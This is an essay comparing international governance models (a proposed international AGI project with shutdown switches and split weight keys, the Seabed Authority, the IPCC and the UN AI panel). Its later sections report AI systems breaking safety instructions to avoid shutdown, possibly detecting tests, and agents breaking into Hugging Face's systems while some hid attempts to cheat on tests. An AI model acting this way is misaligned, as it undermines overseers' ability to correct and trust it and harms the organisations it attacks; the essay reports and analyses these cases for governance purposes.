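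Other indices give quite different results. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) uses one that counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members. On that measure, 111 of the 188 IMF members it covers have no power. These indices are good for identifying votes that could never affect the outcome, though they don't predict how countries will vote.

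### Switches and divided keys

Forethought does not expect voting rules alone to restrain the United States. Once the project had built AGI, the American government might seize the data centres and ignore the board. Forethought therefore adds physical checks. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to shutdown switches. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require six founders acting together.

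The draft treaty provides for dividing the data centres but leaves out the switches and the divided weights, so those two checks would also depend on later decisions by the board.

Dividing a secret in this way is an old and reliable technique. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the proposal, suggests a method devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. In the simplest case, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each of several people receives one point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and find the secret, but one person alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. A more complicated curve can require six points instead of two. The project would probably encrypt the weights with a short key and divide the key.

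This would protect a model in storage, but a model has to be unlocked to run. Once six founders had unlocked it for a data centre in Texas, American officials who took over the building might be able to copy it from the machines. Some chips can keep data encrypted during a computation, which would make theft harder, but the officials would have physical access to the hardware and plenty of time. The model is also vulnerable during training. Its weights change constantly until training ends, so the finished model exists in one piece before anyone can divide it.

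The keys and the votes would also give control to different countries. The United States could block any vote to deploy the model, but any six founders could unlock it, even if the United States was not one of them. The American government would probably object to this before signing.

The number of founders who must agree to use the switches matters even more, and Forethought does not settle it. Suppose any one founder could shut the project down, and each had an independent 5% chance per year of doing so for a bad reason, such as a diplomatic quarrel, a false alarm or a newly elected leader's whim. With nine founders, the chance of at least one bad shutdown in a year would be 1 − 0.95<sup>9</sup>, or 37%. New Zealand could threaten to stop the whole project unless it got better terms on something unrelated. A foreign intelligence service could gain the same power by breaking into the least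 secure of the nine founders' systems. If hospitals and power grids had come to depend on the project's models, a shutdown could be a disaster.

Requiring four founders would work much better. With the same 5% chance for each, bad shutdowns would happen in fewer than one year in a thousand. If the United States did seize the project, and each of the other eight founders had an independent 70% chance of recognising this and using its switch, at least four would do so 94% of the time. Four founders can already block a major decision under the main proposal, so the switches would have the same threshold as the legal veto. The 94% estimate is too high if all eight rely on American intelligence about what is happening inside American data centres.

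Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches. In its milder alternative, each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If each founder owned the chips on its own territory, the allies could destroy half of the project's computing power. That would be an expensive punishment, but running a finished model usually takes far less computing power than training it, so the American half would probably be enough to keep running AGI.

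### What feasibility can justify

Forethought defends these unequal terms much as it defended leaving out most of the world, by arguing that the United States would probably build AGI alone if it had to accept less. The central idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is that giving other countries real influence over a few decisions could secure most of the benefits of an international project. The United States would run everything else, which would also make the project faster.

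The allies could bargain with money and technology. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and the allies could pay part of that. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. In 1964, by contrast, the United States could have built the Intelsat satellites without foreign technology, though it needed other countries to provide ground stations and radio frequencies. The allies' leverage would shrink once the United States had enough chips, and might vanish once it had AGI, so they would need to get the founders' clause and the switches into the treaty at the start.

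The feasibility argument is weaker for China. Forethought encourages China to join and leaves Taiwan off the list of founders partly for that reason. Yet if China bought every share on sale, it would have 23% of the votes, too few to block anything alone, and would have to stop its own frontier training. The Soviet Union rejected a similar bargain over the atomic bomb. It also stayed out of Intelsat and launched a rival network in 1971. That network remained small and did Intelsat little harm, but a rival AGI project would defeat much of the purpose of this one.

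Forethought has become less sure that an international project is desirable. It now gives more weight to the possibility that AI will improve more gradually and that ordinary commercial pressure will lead companies to make AI systems do what people want.

Forethought concedes that its choice of nine founding countries is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". India, which is not a founder, would receive free shares amounting to about 0.9% of the equity if every UN member were in good standing. A board seat requires more than 1% of the investment, so India would have to buy shares to get one. Even if the free shares carried votes, an American would have about 240 times as much voting weight as an Indian.

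Forethought promises outsiders benefits, including a share of the profits and access to some models. But the board would decide who was in good standing, and under the draft treaty the United States might make that decision alone. A government that criticised the project could lose its benefits and have nowhere to appeal.

The feasibility argument is compatible with giving outsiders a vote on some matters. Intelsat's permanent agreement gave every member state an equal vote in its assembly and left daily business to a board with weighted votes. An AGI project could give a similar assembly the final say on a few matters, such as the promise to respect sovereignty and the decision to strip a country of its good standing. The United States would lose little of the control that Forethought thinks it would insist on. The Americans would have been much harder to persuade in 1964. They kept the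 UN out of the first negotiations because they expected developing countries to demand one vote each.

Outsiders might instead put their hopes in the promised renegotiation. Its deadline depends on when AGI arrives, and an expert committee would decide that date if it were in doubt. Forethought's draft does not specify who would appoint the committee. Appointments are not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could choose the experts with its 52% of the vote, and it would have reason to choose people who thought AGI was still some way off.

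## An expert commission with near-binding advice: the International Seabed Authority

Forethought's expert committee would decide only whether AGI had arrived. The International Seabed Authority's expert commission has much wider influence, because its support is almost enough to let a company explore or mine the deep ocean floor. The commission only makes recommendations, but governments can rarely get enough votes to reject a favourable one.

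The Authority controls mining on the seabed outside every country's jurisdiction. That seabed covers about 54% of the ocean's area, according to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026). Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, this seabed and its minerals are "the common heritage of mankind" (reprinted in part in the International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement*, 2025). No state or company may own any part of them, and the Authority must share the financial benefits fairly and protect marine life. Companies mostly want polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt, but nobody has mined them commercially yet. The Authority has signed exploration contracts with 22 contractors, one of which has given up its rights, according to Fasken's *Navigating The Legal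 Depths Of Deep-Sea Mining* (2026).

Like the International Seabed Authority, an AI authority that licensed training runs would decide which companies could profit from an activity whose risks everyone shared.

### How two votes can defeat thirty-four

Each of the Authority's 172 members has one vote in its Assembly. The Assembly elects the Council and the Secretary-General, who runs the Secretariat. But on any matter that also falls to the Council, the Assembly can only accept the Council's recommendation or send it back.

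The Council has 36 members and is divided into four chambers for voting. Twelve of the members hold seats because of their countries' economic interests in the minerals.

| Council members | Seats | Chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 | Their own |
| States with the largest investments in seabed mining | 4 | Their own |
| Major exporters of the same minerals from land | 4 | Their own |
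| Developing states with special interests, such as islands and landlocked countries | 6 | One chamber for developing states |
| Members chosen to balance the regions | 18 | The developing states among them join the same chamber; the others have none |

Governments nominate the experts on the Legal and Technical Commission, and the Council elects them. It elected 41 for the term from 2023 to 2027. The commission examines applications, monitors contractors and drafts rules. It can also recommend that the Authority take a case to court, as the International Seabed Authority's *Mapping of the Mandates* (2022) records.

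A company that wants to explore or mine first needs a member state to sponsor it. It then submits a plan of work, with an assessment of the likely environmental effects and a programme to study what lives in the area. It normally has to propose enough seabed for two mines, and the Authority reserves one site for itself or for developing countries. The Commission reviews the plan and, if its members cannot agree, decides by a simple majority.

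Section 3, paragraph 11(a), of the annex to the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) requires the Council to approve a plan that the Commission recommends, unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally takes effect after 60 days. If the Commission opposes a plan or makes no recommendation, the Council can still approve it by a two-thirds vote, as long as no chamber has a majority against it.

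In a chamber of four, two members can prevent a majority, so 34 of the 36 Council members could vote against a recommended plan and still fail to reject it. If the other two were among the four big investors, they might have sponsored the application. The Convention's original 1982 rule made rejection even harder by requiring a consensus, but it excluded the applicant's sponsors from the count, which the 1994 clause does not.

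Suppose the Commission recommends a harmful plan, and each Council member independently has a 70% chance of voting to reject it, like the nine members voting on an AI release. A simple majority rule would stop the plan 99% of the time, and a two-thirds rule 74% of the time. The actual rule would stop it only about 25% of the time, mainly because each of the three small chambers has a 35% chance of falling short of the three votes it needs to reject the plan.

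On the same assumptions, a vote of 34 to 2 would imply odds of about 600 billion to one that the plan was harmful. No commission is reliable enough to justify ignoring such a vote. But the chambers exist to protect interests rather than to find the truth. States that had invested in seabed mining feared that a large majority of other states would refuse them permits, and the rule protects them strongly against this. It gives no comparable protection to an island state that fears for its fisheries, because two island states in the large developing-country chamber cannot block anything.

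Elected governments keep more control at earlier stages. They choose the experts, and under the Convention the Council must adopt mining rules by consensus, so a single member can delay them. According to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*, the Authority has been working on commercial mining rules since 2014. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) lists liability and the sharing of benefits among the unresolved issues. The annual session in July 2026 ended without agreement.

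This combination is dangerous because one objector can block the safety rules, and two supporters may still be able to get a mining plan approved without them. Under another clause of the 1994 Agreement, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining permit can give the Council two years to finish the rules. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider the application. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, invoked this clause in 2021, and the two years ran out in July 2023. Many Council members have said that mining should not begin before the rules are complete, but they disagree about what they could lawfully do with an application.

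An AI authority could use the same voting rule to block models instead of approving them. If its experts found a model unsafe, the finding would stand unless two-thirds of the governments voted to overrule it. The experts' mistakes would then tend to delay safe models rather than let unsafe ones through. The developer would still need a way to challenge a mistaken finding.

### The experts and the industry

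The Commission normally meets in private. Its members see commercial secrets about mineral deposits, which the Convention forbids them to disclose. That is a good reason to close discussions of ore quality, but a poor one to close discussions of harm to marine life. Consultants who reviewed the Authority in 2016 recommended more open meetings, and the Assembly endorsed the idea in 2017.

Critics also object to the Commission's membership. Before the Council enlarged it in 2023, campaigners counted only three ecologists among its 30 members and complained that about a fifth worked for organisations with exploration contracts. The Convention bars members from having a financial interest in seabed mining, but it is less clear whether a salary from a public research institute that holds a contract counts. Several contractors are such institutes, including Germany's geological survey and the French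 ocean research institute Ifremer. They also employ many of the people who know most about the deep seabed, so governments may well nominate their staff. Excluding all these employees would reduce conflicts of interest but also deprive the Commission of expertise.

Most of the Authority's information about a mining site comes from the contractor, which surveys the area, studies its wildlife and reports each year. In January 2026 the Secretary-General asked every contractor about possible breaches of its obligations. All 21 replied that there was nothing to report, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's order in *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026). Although the replies alone gave no reason to ask more, the Commission picked out two contractors for further questions. One footnote in its report cited the website of an American government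 agency.

The dispute over Michael Lodge, Secretary-General from 2017 to 2024, concerned the staff rather than the experts. In *Secret Data, Tiny Islands and a Quest for Treasure on the Ocean Floor* (2022), Eric Lipton of the *New York Times* reported that the Secretariat had shared data about valuable reserved areas with executives connected to The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm. Those areas were meant to benefit developing countries. The Authority and the company said the sharing was lawful. In 2023 a German minister, Franziska Brantner, accused Lodge of abandoning his neutrality by opposing governments that wanted to slow mining approvals. He rejected the accusation.

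This evidence does not prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires evidence that industry pushed a decision away from the public interest. Greenpeace complained in *Deep Trouble* (2020) that the Authority had never turned down an application to explore, but the applications might all have met the legal conditions. The Authority has also approved no commercial mining. The evidence does show that the industry had several routes to influence. The voting rule makes each one more valuable, because a company that persuades a majority of the Commission needs only two friendly governments in the right chamber.

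In August 2024 member states replaced Lodge with Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer, by 79 votes to 34. Her supporters expected her to be more open and more independent of the industry. That year the Commission also adopted criteria for publicly identifying contractors that failed to answer concerns about their work, and the Authority published terms for informal meetings between contractors and Commission members. These meetings may give the experts better information, but they also bring the experts closer to the companies they oversee.

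Reform has been uneven since then. At the July 2026 session, the Assembly again postponed an overdue review of the Authority's performance and gave mining companies provisional observer status, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026). The environmental group WWF objected that granting this status sent the wrong signal while the Authority was investigating contractors. One advantage of observer status over private contact is that other delegates can hear what the companies argue. By then more than 45 countries supported a moratorium on mining until scientists understood its effects. They could attract a great deal of attention in the Assembly but could not be sure of defeating a recommended plan in the Council.

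### What the judges may review

The Seabed Disputes Chamber, eleven judges at the tribunal in Hamburg, can hear disputes between the Authority, its contractors and member states. Under Article 189 of the Convention, the judges cannot declare the Authority's rules invalid or substitute their own discretion for the Authority's. They can decide whether the Authority applied its rules to a particular contractor in breach of a contract or the Convention, whether it exceeded its jurisdiction or misused its power, and whether it owes damages. A United Nations commentary from the drafting of the Convention explained that judges who substituted their discretion would in effect take over the Authority's job.

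Under IMOA's *Section 4. The Authority*, a quarter of the Authority's members (43 of 172) can also require the Assembly to ask the judges for an advisory opinion before it votes on a proposal. The opinion would address whether the proposal fits the Convention, so it would not help states that thought a lawful proposal was unwise.

Nobody brought a dispute over the Authority's conduct to the judges until June 2026. The Commission had singled out two contractors, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining, both subsidiaries of The Metals Company, which had begun seeking American permission to mine. The Commission asked NORI, among other things, whether it had shared data from its exploration contract with anyone outside that contract. NORI asked for the factual and legal basis of the inquiry, and the Commission's chair replied that she could not speak for her colleagues until they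 next met. NORI then sued, while its application for a five-year contract extension was before the same Commission.

The Authority argued that NORI had sued too early, because the Authority had only asked questions and the Commission's advice could not affect anyone's rights until the Council acted. That was a fair description of the inquiry, but it would be misleading for a plan of work, which can take effect if the Council does nothing.

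On 18 July the judges unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process, explain its procedure and give NORI the information it needed to answer. They reasoned that the Authority may decide whether to investigate a contractor and what to conclude, but must treat it fairly. Later compensation cannot make up for a company's lost chance to be heard. The order was temporary and left the merits undecided. NORI's parent, The Metals Company, celebrated the outcome in a press release, *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026), but the victory was partial because the judges did not grant NORI's request to suspend the inquiry.

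The judges also cited a 2018 report in which the Secretary-General warned, about the Commission, that "an inherent conflict of interest exists" when the body that approves contracts also enforces them. The Authority replied in 2026 that international organisations often give one organ both jobs, and it promised to keep the inquiry separate from NORI's application for an extension. Separate committees would be a stronger safeguard than this promise, because the same people cannot easily set aside in one proceeding what they learned in the other.

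Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) concludes that contractors can now challenge the Authority early in an investigation. This protects them from arbitrary treatment, but it could also help a rich company delay the investigation. Conservation groups have no equivalent right to sue. A member state could argue that an approval breached the Authority's duty to protect marine life, but the judges could not correct the approval if the Authority had followed the law and merely judged the evidence badly.

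AI would make that limit more serious. A court could require an authority to show OpenAI the evidence against a model and let the company reply, but the court would be much less able to decide whether the model was safe. If judges had the final say on safety, the expert panel would in practice become one witness among several. But if judges could never look at the evidence, a careless panel could avoid correction by following the right procedure.

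### The American route around the Authority

The United States helped to shape the Authority but never joined it. The Reagan administration rejected the 1982 rules, partly because they would have required companies to share mining technology. The 1994 Agreement removed that requirement and freed governments from financing the Authority's own mining company. It also offered a Council seat to the state with the largest economy when the Convention took effect, which was the United States. Had it joined, the United States would have sat in the consumers' chamber and needed only one ally there to ensure approval of any plan the Commission recommended.

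The U.S. Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994) records that the United States signed the Agreement on 29 July 1994 and that President Clinton sent it to the Senate that October, along with the Convention. The Senate has never approved either. The other members therefore remain bound by the large concessions they made, though the country they most wanted to attract never joined. A founding agreement for an AI authority could avoid this by making such concessions expire unless the country they were meant to attract joined by a fixed date.

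In April 2025 Trump ordered his officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. The Metals Company applied within days through an American subsidiary. Its first application covered about 25,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, and a later one covered about 65,000, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. The company supported its bid with research from the previous 15 years, and its subsidiaries had held contracts with the Authority for most of that time. A regulator that lets companies gather most of the evidence may also make it easier for them to leave.

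The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the responsible US agency, has since certified the company's exploration application. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026, claiming that NOAA had withheld the environmental studies from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). If they are right, the American route shares the Commission's secrecy problem. In November the company said it expected a decision on both its exploration licence and its mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Other companies are following, including Deep Sea Minerals Corp., whose progress Schuler (2026) describes in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed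 Mining Move*.

The Authority still has some leverage. Under Article 137 of the Convention, its members must not recognise mineral rights that a company obtains outside the system, which could make the metals hard to process or sell in those countries. The Metals Company evidently thinks the Authority's contracts are worth keeping, since its subsidiaries went to court over them while it was seeking American permits. If the Authority refused to extend the contracts, the company would lose its alternative to the American permits, but the Authority has no ships to stop it from mining.

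A frontier AI developer could leave an international authority's system more easily than The Metals Company can. The Metals Company has to work on a seabed that nearly every country regards as shared, while an AI developer could train its models in a data centre at home with its own government's permission. The authority's members could restrain the developer by controlling its access to chips or markets, but only if they were willing to do so even when a government as powerful as the United States backed the developer.

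## Scientific panels: the IPCC and the UN panel on AI

Governments can ignore a scientific panel far more easily than they can overrule the Seabed Authority's commission, so a panel has influence only if people believe it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks governments to approve its main conclusions, which makes it harder for them to disown those conclusions later. The UN's new panel on AI publishes without seeking government approval.

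### How the IPCC writes a report

Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and it had 195 member governments when it finished its sixth assessment in 2023. Its unpaid authors review published research and judge how reliable it is, but the IPCC does no research of its own. Each assessment includes long reports on the physical science, the effects of climate change and the ways to limit it, followed by a synthesis.

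Governments agree on the outline of each IPCC report and elect a bureau of scientists to run the work. Governments and accredited organisations nominate authors, but the bureau chooses among them for expertise and for a balance of regions, sexes and career stages. For the sixth assessment it chose 721 people from 2,858 nominees.

Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments comment on the second. Governments then comment again on the summary. Review editors for each chapter check that the authors have dealt with every comment. The 2021 report on the physical science drew more than 78,000 comments, and the IPCC published them with the authors' replies.

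Finally, delegates meet the authors for a week or more and go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line until nobody objects. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. Governments accept those chapters as a whole, without editing them.

Most sentences win the agreement of all 195 governments because a delegate can ask for different wording instead of rejecting a sentence, and this gives governments their influence. If nobody compromised, and each government had an independent 1% chance of rejecting a sentence, only 14% of sentences would be accepted.

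### What governments change

Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with approved texts in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016). Summaries usually grew during government review and approval, by 17% to 53% in recent assessments. In the one summary the researchers followed through every stage, its authors made most of the changes before the final meeting, largely to make the text clearer and more rigorous. Several of the researchers had helped run an IPCC working group, so they had some reason to think well of the process.

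They also found that summaries shrank when the subject was politically sensitive and governments could not agree. In Berlin in April 2014, for example, governments removed graphs from the draft summary on limiting climate change. The graphs grouped countries by income and showed emissions rising fast in upper-middle-income countries, which include China. Governments were about to negotiate the Paris Agreement, and some developing countries feared that richer ones would use the grouping to assign them new obligations. The full report kept the analysis.

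Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained to the organisers that governments had deleted nearly three-quarters of the text on his subject. Because the text needed consensus, any one country could block it, and governments had cut whatever made any one of them uncomfortable.

Some of the objections had merit. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had also worked on the report, discussed the dispute in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014). The way a graph groups countries affects who looks responsible. A graph of emissions since 1850, for example, would have made Europe and the United States look more responsible. But printing both graphs would have given readers more information than printing neither.

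In return for this influence, governments endorse the science. In 2021 all of them, including the big oil exporters, approved the statement that humans have unequivocally warmed the planet. This commitment has proved fairly weak. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, but two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report. In January 2026 Trump ordered the US government to leave the IPCC.

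### The Himalayan glaciers

Approval by governments does little to catch factual errors. In 2007 an IPCC chapter on Asia stated that the Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the same rate. Glaciers that thick could not melt so quickly. The date came from a WWF report, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the chapter's authors and review editors let it stand, and the IPCC withdrew it only in January 2010. Delegates had never gone through the claim line by line because it was not in the summary.

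The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In August 2010 the council judged the process successful overall, but found that review editors needed more authority, that some authors had expressed high confidence in vague claims, and that the IPCC had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The IPCC then adopted such a policy, along with a procedure for correcting errors and clearer guidance on sources from outside scientific journals.

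A panel on AI has to rely much more on such sources. Developers publish a lot of the important evidence on their own websites, and a journal article may describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

### Resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's 40 members are to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add briefs on particular subjects.

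The UN panel on AI is not allowed to cover military AI, so its first report left out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological weapons. This is a large gap because companies and armies can often use the same model.

Members serve for three years and represent only themselves. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so once appointed. The resolution leaves open who decides whether an interest counts as a conflict, whether the public may see the disclosures, and when a member should stand aside.

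The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In March 2026 they chose Bengio, who is Canadian, and Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting with no regulatory power.

The UN provides staff from its existing budget, and the resolution invites governments, companies and foundations to give more, provided the gifts are public. The donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. None of them builds frontier AI, but the resolution does not bar OpenAI or Google from contributing.

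The UN's AI panel is independent of governments partly because negotiations over its rules failed. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say over nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence it. The two sides could not agree on detailed operating principles, so the General Assembly passed a vague resolution that omitted those principles.

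Governments kept one strong form of control, because the Assembly can decide at a 2027 review whether the panel should continue. The panel's first comprehensive report is due the same year, according to its launch announcement (2026). Members may hesitate to offend governments that are about to decide the panel's future.

### Choosing the forty

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men, and in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov.

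The American objection exaggerates the panel's power, since the panel cannot set or enforce rules. But governments might later use its findings to justify rules, as they have used the IPCC's. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, joined the panel despite their government's vote. The United States had one vote on the list of members and no say over the panel's text, whereas the IPCC's procedure would have let it object sentence by sentence.

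### What the July report found

The members published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after their first meeting. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concludes that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. One study it cites found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Models may also detect when someone is testing them. The panel says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because if they wait for clear evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act.

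The report describes an industry concentrated in very few places. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. Most countries lack the expertise to assess a frontier model for themselves.

Much of the report concerns more ordinary uses. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, a standard chatbot improved performance in mathematics practice by 48%, and a version that gave guided hints improved it by 127%. Students who had relied on the standard chatbot did poorly in a later assessment. Translation software has mistranslated "antibiotics" as "insecticides" when describing intravenous treatment to speakers of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

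The text represents a "broad consensus" and names no dissenters, but members don't have to endorse every point. Where research conflicts, the panel usually gives the range. On the economy, for example, one cautious estimate is that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while in a scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. The panel also lists questions it cannot yet answer with confidence, such as how much AI would help a terrorist group start a pandemic.

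This is honest, but it helps delegates less than an IPCC report would. When the IPCC calls something "very likely", it means at least 90% probable. The AI panel has no such scale, so a reader cannot easily tell a well-established result from the finding of one recent study.

The executive summary also contains mistakes that outside reviewers might have caught. It says automated laboratories have sped up materials discovery more than tenfold, but in the main text that figure refers to the amount of data they produce. It also says over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, while the main text gives roughly 60%, for the United States alone, and counts from 1940. These errors matter less than the one about the glaciers, but busy ministers may read only the summary. The panel plans to consult outside experts before its full report.

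The panel also departed in places from its non-prescriptive mandate. It describes a move from regulating content to regulating the design of AI systems as the "most urgent governance shift required". It also calls a UN-based platform a promising place for developers and governments to talk. That may be good advice, but UN officials run the panel's secretariat, and the UN would benefit from such a platform. The panel has some protection from UN influence, because the people who help with drafting answer to the panel on content and the UN cannot veto its findings.

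### The brief on the Hugging Face attack

The panel's first brief, published on 21 September, dealt with an incident during the summer in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face's systems while being tested by OpenAI. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some hid their attempts to cheat on the tests, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

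The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), names three conditions for losing control of AI: the AI has a goal its developers did not intend, it is able to pursue that goal, and its environment allows it to. Bengio said that all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The brief separates what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

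Delegates could use that separation to decide which part of the advice to question. The brief also came out within months of the attack, which would be impossible under the IPCC's procedures. The panel saved time by releasing an unedited version, and Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

### Advice without approval

The International AI Safety Report gives governments a somewhat larger role. It dates from the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and was inspired by the IPCC, according to Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents*. Bengio chairs this report as well. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what to do with the comments. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

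The United States declined to back the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), as TIME reported in February 2026. It was still published. The same objection would have blocked an IPCC summary, though in that case the United States might have negotiated the wording and accepted the result.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
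|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors | A bureau elected by governments | The Secretary-General, with the General Assembly's approval | The chair |
| Governments' part in the text | They comment on drafts and approve the summary | None | Their nominees comment on drafts |
| Time between full reports | Six or seven years | One year | About one year |
| What one hostile government can do | Block a sentence | Vote against the list of members | Withhold its support |

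The two AI reports are not independent checks on each other. Bengio is involved in both, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for some of its central claims, including the evidence dilemma. In the example of the nine voters, a second report greatly reduced the danger only because it was based on separate data. A delegate who finds the same claim in both AI reports should be only a little more confident than after reading one.

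### Who sits on the panel, and what they can see

By Oweke's count, four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The nationality limit does not prevent this, because it is based on members' citizenship, not where their employers are based. Joëlle Barral, for example, is an executive at Google DeepMind but counts as a French member. The employer limit allows two members per company, so in principle twenty companies could fill the panel. A cap on the industry's total share of seats would prevent this.

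On the day the brief came out, a reporter asked Barral about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had warned that AI might kill everyone within the decade. She answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, her remark is not evidence of capture. Google would certainly benefit from calmer headlines, but Ressa, who does not work for a developer, also criticised apocalyptic talk, and Bengio warned against "shouting very loudly". Bengio has a different interest to declare, as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer AI.

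The panel's lack of data is probably a bigger problem than its members' salaries. The July report acknowledges that government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share. The panel's mandate covers only existing research, so the panel cannot run its own tests. Even the numbers of agents and messages in the Hugging Face attack had been public since August, when the testing organisation METR released them. Guterres responded to the brief by encouraging experts from the leading companies to engage with the panel, but the companies can still decide what to show it.

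Most members are computer scientists or engineers. The exceptions include Sonia Livingstone, who studies children and digital media, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, and Leslie Teo, who worked as an economist before moving into AI. The panel has little expertise from other fields, yet it has to assess jobs, elections and the effectiveness of laws.

The section on employment suggests how a few more social scientists might help the panel. The panel cites an American study that found a relative fall of about 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish research that found almost no effect on pay or hours. It treats the contrast as evidence that institutions change AI's effects. That could be true, but the American finding is for the youngest workers and uses later data, while the main Danish results cover workers of all ages. The results might have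 differed even if the two countries had the same institutions.

An annual report is quick by scientific standards, but if the trend in software tasks continued, AI systems would be able to complete tasks three to eight times as long by the time the next report came out. Over six years, the shortest IPCC cycle, task length would grow more than a thousandfold. Briefs help, but an authority that had to rule on a single model within weeks would need full-time technical staff as well as 40 experts with other jobs.

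### Giving a panel more power

Qinghua Lu, an AI engineer on the panel, points to aviation as a model for incident reporting and independent scrutiny. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents. It cannot regulate airlines, but it can compel companies and witnesses to provide evidence. The transport secretary must reply in writing to its recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

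An AI panel with the power to compel evidence could require a developer to hand over the results of every test of a model, including those the company would rather not share. The General Assembly could not grant this power alone, because its resolutions do not bind companies. The United States and China would have to write it into their own laws. The panel would have to keep some evidence secret, such as instructions a model gave for making a weapon. Outsiders would then have trouble checking its conclusions, as they do with the seabed commission, so a second team should have access to the same evidence.

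Governments would find it easier to accept a duty to reply. Britain already has one in climate policy, where ministers must publish their reasons if they set a limit on emissions that differs from their advisers' recommendation. If the panel found that a model often exceeded its instructions and a government allowed its release anyway, the government would have to explain whether it disputed the finding or thought the benefits were worth the risk. The release could still go ahead, but other countries would know which judgement to challenge. The duty would work best for findings about particular models, since a government can answer a survey of the whole field with generalities.

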